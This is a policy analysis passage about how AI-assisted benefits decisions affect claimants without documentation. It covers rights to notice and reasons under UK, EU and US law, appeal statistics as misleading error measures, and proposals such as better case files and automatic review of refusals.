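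In a US programme called SOAR, caseworkers help people who are homeless or at risk of it claim disability benefits. They collect each applicant's medical records and write a summary of how the person's condition affects them, which a doctor can sign. About two-thirds of these first applications succeed, a much higher share than for disability claims in general. The comparison overstates the programme's effect because caseworkers can choose people who seem likely to qualify. But the method suits these applicants, since a person sleeping rough may have been to four hospitals and have papers from none of them. The instrument-based SSDI estimates also suggest that early help brings forward awards that people would otherwise get only on appeal.

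Advisers mainly reduce unequal access to documentation. They do not correct the excess weight a tool gives to documents, and may increase the harm it does. If a tool favours any file with an adviser's letter, funding advisers for half the applicants gives that half an unearned advantage over the rest.

People the advisers don't reach could lose out even if the tool weighs everything correctly. Suppose advisers in group B obtain genuine letters for 150 of the 300 eligible people who lacked one, and for none of the 450 ineligible people. Those 150 now succeed, but only 150 of the remaining 600 people without letters are eligible, so the chance that any one of them qualifies falls from 40% to 25%. A caseworker who used to phone people at 40% might not at 25%. As advisers help more applicants, it becomes more important for the agency to find out why the others still have no letter.

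## Notice, reasons and appeal when a claim fails for lack of documents

Suppose DWP refuses the second Denise, who sent only her questionnaire. She normally has a month to ask the department to reconsider and, if it refuses her again, another month to appeal to an independent tribunal. Both steps are free, and she doesn't need a lawyer for either. But she has no adviser to ask and no specialist to write to, so she has to work out for herself why her claim failed and what would change the decision.

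### Finding out that AI was involved

A refusal for "insufficient evidence" could result from either of two mistakes. The case manager may have read the claimant's questionnaire and wrongly found it unconvincing, or may have relied on an AI summary that left out her account of getting dressed. More evidence would help with the first mistake. To correct the second, she only has to point to the right page, but she won't know that unless someone tells her about the summary.

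UK law gives Denise a specific right to be told about automation only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that rely on health data, as hers would, face tighter limits. But DWP says its staff make all decisions on entitlement, so a summary or triage score would normally fall outside these safeguards. Denise can ask for a copy of her personal data in any case. Counsel notes that government departments must now publish records of their algorithmic tools, but these describe a tool in general, not what it did with her claim.

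The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bans solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent allows them. The EU's highest court has interpreted this ban broadly, ruling in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a benefits score that staff almost always follow might also count as an automated decision. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

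The EU's AI Act goes further because it can cover a tool even when a person makes the final decision. Human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, according to the Commission guidance quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). In the benefits examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, tools that assess eligibility, rank applications or flag them for investigation are high-risk. Tools that only translate applications or summarise medical reports are exempt, on the reasoning that the case handler must review the reports anyway.

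That exemption depends on case handlers reading the originals. The Home Office's asylum pilots did not establish that they do. A claimant could therefore have the least right to know about the tools that can most easily leave out her own words. This may change, because the classification guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 were only a draft.

#### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for benefits tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, and the duty of public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Systems already in use by December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply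 by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. An agency with an existing tool may therefore have more than three years before it owes claimants any notice under the Act.

A separate part of the Act, *Article 86*, gives a person whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendment did not postpone this article, so it should apply from 2 August 2026, the default date in *Article 113*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. The exception for older systems may also limit it. Until a court or the Commission settles how far the right applies, an agency could plausibly refuse a request. AlgoSoc also points out that the right does not apply where the GDPR already provides one.

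The United States has no general right of this kind. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for benefits decisions. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision. The 2025 memorandum binds federal bodies such as the Social Security Administration, but not the state agencies that decide most claims for Medicaid, food benefits and unemployment insurance.

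### Finding out what was missing

UK public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, as the Supreme Court judge Philip Sales explains in a lecture, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025). However, Counsel reports that benefits claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

An explanation can meet that duty without helping the claimant much. If the letter only mentions a lack of medical evidence, Denise may conclude that she needs a report she cannot get. It would help her more to read that the department accepts she has arthritis but not that she needs help to dress. The letter could also explain that her questionnaire was the only evidence on dressing, and that a phone call or a statement from her neighbour would count. As in the refund experiments, vague refusals favour people whose representative can work out which fact is missing.

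Courts distrust reasons that an official constructs after someone challenges a decision. Sales expects courts to be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because giving reasons at the time may be difficult, but wants judges to examine those reasons carefully. Judges should be especially careful with reasons written by language models, which can produce a convincing rationale for a decision they had no part in.

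In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Recipients must get adequate notice of the reasons, be able to speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and receive a decision that identifies the evidence behind it. They may bring a lawyer, but the state need not provide one. The court rejected written submissions as a substitute for appearing in person because many recipients could not write effectively or get professional help.

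Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. One reason was that those decisions usually depended on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports". This argument is reasonable for someone whose doctors have written such reports but weak for someone who has none. Both cases concerned people already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution gives new applicants the same protection. Federal rules do, however, entitle people refused Medicaid or food benefits to a hearing.

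### Explaining a decision and contesting it

Even a clear explanation may not let a claimant show that the decision was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why they lost, but cannot check the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it.

Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but be unable to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the appeal body may have no clear standards. They may also win, but nobody corrects the record. Most rules on explanation address only the first problem.

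Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, credit and government benefits. In the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart does not claim that access caused the difference, and there are good reasons for caution. People with strong cases and good lawyers are more likely to obtain evidence, and one researcher classified every case. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases.

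Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision with altered inputs, without seeing the model's code. Denise could resubmit her file without the line "no medical evidence supplied" and see whether the recommendation changed. This would let an individual claimant use the audit's paired-file test. The test could reveal that a document was given too much weight, but it would not get her any new evidence about her condition. Stewart also suggests that licensed representatives should handle this access in high-risk fields. Unless the state paid for them, the test would be available mainly to people who already had help.

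Agencies can also deny that a tool mattered. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which people must justify their request for evidence with facts they could learn only from that evidence. In one Canadian case, immigration authorities described their Chinook software as merely a user interface, although it controlled how officers saw applicants' information and let them choose from prepared reasons for refusal. A benefits agency could describe a summary tool in the same way.

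### What the case file should show

A better file would avoid some of these disputes. The legal scholar Herwig Hofmann argues in *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the record of an automated procedure must include the information the system consulted, kept and discarded, in a form people can read. As systems grow more complex, a reviewer learns less about any individual decision from general accounts of how they work, and so needs a record of the steps taken in that case.

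Hofmann bases the argument on EU rights to a fair hearing, access to the file and an effective remedy. These rights bind national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law, but many benefits decisions rest on national law alone. The practical reasons for such a file apply to those decisions too.

For Denise's claim, the file would contain the summary exactly as the case manager saw it, with each statement linked to a page. It would also list the documents the tool read and any it could not, the databases it searched, with the date of each entry, and any past cases it retrieved. Those cases are about other people, so she should see them without names. The agency should also record which version of the model it used, because developers update and retire models, and a later version may not reproduce the result.

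DWP already has to send claimants the relevant documents it holds when they appeal. A summary that the case manager relied on would seem to qualify, but most claimants wouldn't receive it if they had to request it, so the department could send it with the refusal. A short note that the tool did not use pages 14 to 16 would be more useful to Denise than a technical log of several hundred lines.

Even a complete record has limits. It can prove that a model received her questionnaire, but not how much the questionnaire influenced the output.

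### Sending other proof

Once Denise knows what was missing, she can send a diary, a statement from her neighbour or a later medical report. UK tribunals accept new evidence, unlike the South African appeals that the High Court ruled against. But the tribunal must judge her condition as it was on the date of DWP's original decision. If she finally sees a rheumatologist six months later, a letter that describes only her condition at that appointment may not help much. An adviser would know to ask the doctor how long she has probably needed help.

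The reconsideration has to be a fresh look at the evidence. A second member of staff who starts from the same summary may repeat the first one's mistake and take the second refusal as confirmation of the first. The reviewer should read the original documents first and phone the claimant if she could describe what they leave out. The tribunal offers such a conversation, but only to claimants who persist that long, and new claimants receive nothing from the benefit while they wait.

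### Whether any of these laws covers a lack of documents

None of these laws names people without documents as a group to protect. Data protection law and US due process each give everyone the same procedural rights. US constitutional law does not give poverty the special protection it gives race.

In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty has required authorities since April 2011 to consider the effect of their policies on people with protected characteristics, such as age, disability, race and sex. Lacking a payslip is not a protected characteristic, but a demand for documents can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share one at a particular disadvantage and the authority cannot justify it. Disabled people can also ask for reasonable adjustments. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the assessment process for Employment and Support Allowance put people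 with mental health problems at a substantial disadvantage, partly because they had difficulty gathering evidence. The court left open whether DWP had to collect the evidence for them.

Denise could use disability law in this way, but a healthy cleaner with no record of her cash wages could not. The cleaner's nearest protection is a separate duty to consider inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage, in force in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021. This duty applies to public bodies' strategic decisions, so it might influence how an agency designs its evidence rules, but it would not overturn a refusal.

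European human rights law is broader. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list of prohibited grounds of discrimination, which includes property and social origin. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality* warns that AI in social services can reproduce socioeconomic bias and calls for an effective, independent investigation when someone alleges discrimination. A claimant could argue that a preference for documents is a form of this bias, but would have to prove a pattern, and one refusal letter is not enough to do that.

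The AI Act's impact assessment could help because it will require agencies to identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the harm it may cause them. An agency could include people with few records, though the Act does not specifically require this. The 2026 amendment also allows agencies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but does not require them to look for it. Whether a claimant sent a payslip is not normally sensitive data, so an agency would not need this permission to test for documentation privilege.

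### Who appeals and who wins

By September 2019, DWP had made about 4.2 million PIP decisions since the benefit began. Of these, claimants had appealed about 10% and tribunals had overturned about 5%. Ministers cited the 5% as a sign that most decisions were right. Campaigners instead cited claimants' success rate at appeal hearings, which was about three-quarters and has since fallen to around two-thirds.

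Neither figure is an error rate. Calculating the 5% means counting every decision that nobody appealed as correct, including awards that claimants had no reason to challenge. The three-quarters covers only people who had enough confidence, energy or help to reach a hearing. Suppose 1,000 people are refused, 100 appeal and 70 win. If each win corrected a mistake, at least 7% of the refusals were wrong. Nobody has examined the other 900, so the true figure could be as high as 97%.

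US health insurance provides a rare comparison between the results of appeals and a review of a sample of all refusals. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide publicly funded cover mainly for people aged 65 and over. The US health department's inspector general found that these insurers overturned 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016, but people appealed only 1% of denials. The inspector general later reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals of advance approval for treatment from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's rules. In some of these cases, the insurer had refused for lack of documents even though the records already in the file were sufficient.

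The two studies cover different years and partly different kinds of denial, and some appeals succeed because of new evidence. Even so, the gap between 75% and 13% is a strong reason not to use the first figure as a substitute for the second. The sampled investigations of US unemployment claims also found that most denials were correct.

Appeals are also a poor guide to which group suffers more errors. In the earlier invented example of an agency's false-denial rates, people with documents might be more likely to appeal and to win.

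| | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 100 | 600 |
| Share who appeal | 40% | 10% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 36 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 64 | 570 |

An agency that looked only at successful appeals would think it made slightly more mistakes about people with documents. If it then trained a model on the corrected decisions, the model would learn from 570 uncorrected refusals of people without documents and 64 of people with them.

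There is little direct data on how documents affect the decision to appeal. In the US disability study, claimants with an early representative appealed more often than similar claimants without one, but the difference may only reflect the kinds of claims representatives take on.

### Correcting refusals that nobody appeals

An agency that finds a fault in one case can look for others like it. From 2011, DWP moved people from an older benefit to Employment and Support Allowance without properly checking whether they qualified for extra means-tested payments. Many did not know they were missing anything, so they had no reason to appeal. The department later reviewed about 600,000 cases and by June 2021 had paid £613 million in arrears to about 118,000 people.

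UK rules let DWP correct official errors at any time, but not if the claimant contributed to the mistake. A summary that omitted part of Denise's questionnaire would probably qualify as an official error. A refusal because she sent no report might not, even if an otherwise identical applicant who sent one would have won. With a good record of what the tool used, the department could find faulty summaries by searching its files, but it would need new information from claimants to find refusals caused by a missing report.

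Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that could find people guilty of fraud without human involvement. The software sent questions to their online accounts, which many no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93%. Refusals for missing documents are probably wrong less often, but appeal statistics could not have produced Michigan's figure.

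#### Ombudsmen and courts

An ombudsman can investigate a pattern from a single complaint, for free. After a woman complained that the Employment and Support Allowance error had cost her about £80 a week for five years, the UK's parliamentary ombudsman recommended compensation for her in 2021 and urged DWP to let others in her position claim it too. But an ombudsman depends on what the agency discloses and usually cannot force it to act. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

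In the EU, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can request, through the authorities that supervise AI systems, the documentation that the AI Act requires. That could give them evidence that no claimant could get alone. But agencies and suppliers will not have to produce most of the documents for benefits tools until the high-risk rules apply.

Litigation can stop a practice for everyone, as it did with Robodebt, but it is slow and requires a claimant who can be found and represented. In the UK, people normally have three months to seek judicial review, a limit Sales thinks could be almost impossible to meet when a system's workings are hidden. He suggests that courts extend the limit, group similar cases and expect authorities to disclose information before a claim begins. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would also require the authority to explain the system's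 results, because it holds the information.

These are one judge's proposals, not settled law, and Sales sees limits to them. UK courts are reluctant to treat a policy's overall error rate as grounds for striking it down, so proof that a tool refuses many eligible people who lack documents might not be enough. Courts may also let an authority keep an expensive system while it fixes the fault. When a ruling corrects DWP's interpretation of benefits law, other claimants generally gain only from the date of the ruling.

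#### Automatic review

An agency could avoid much of this by reviewing every refusal for missing documents before it takes effect, without the claimant having to ask. A staff member who had not seen the recommendation would read the original file and phone the claimant, and could accept a spoken answer or request a record directly.

In the example above, the agency refused 3,000 people without documents, 600 of them wrongly. Suppose staff call these applicants, spend an average of 30 minutes on each case, reach half of them, and correct 80% of the wrong refusals among the people they reach.

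600 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 240 wrong refusals corrected

That is eight times as many as appeals corrected, and it would take 1,500 hours, or about six hours per correction. Some calls would also lead to mistaken awards, and all 3,000 people would wait longer. An agency with too few staff could start with a random sample, which would also let it estimate its error rate, and then extend the review to the kinds of cases where it found the most mistakes.

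The calls would still miss half the group, probably including many people without a stable address or a working phone. The agency could keep their claims open and try to reach them through a shelter, a clinic or another service they already use, instead of recording their silence as a failure to provide evidence.
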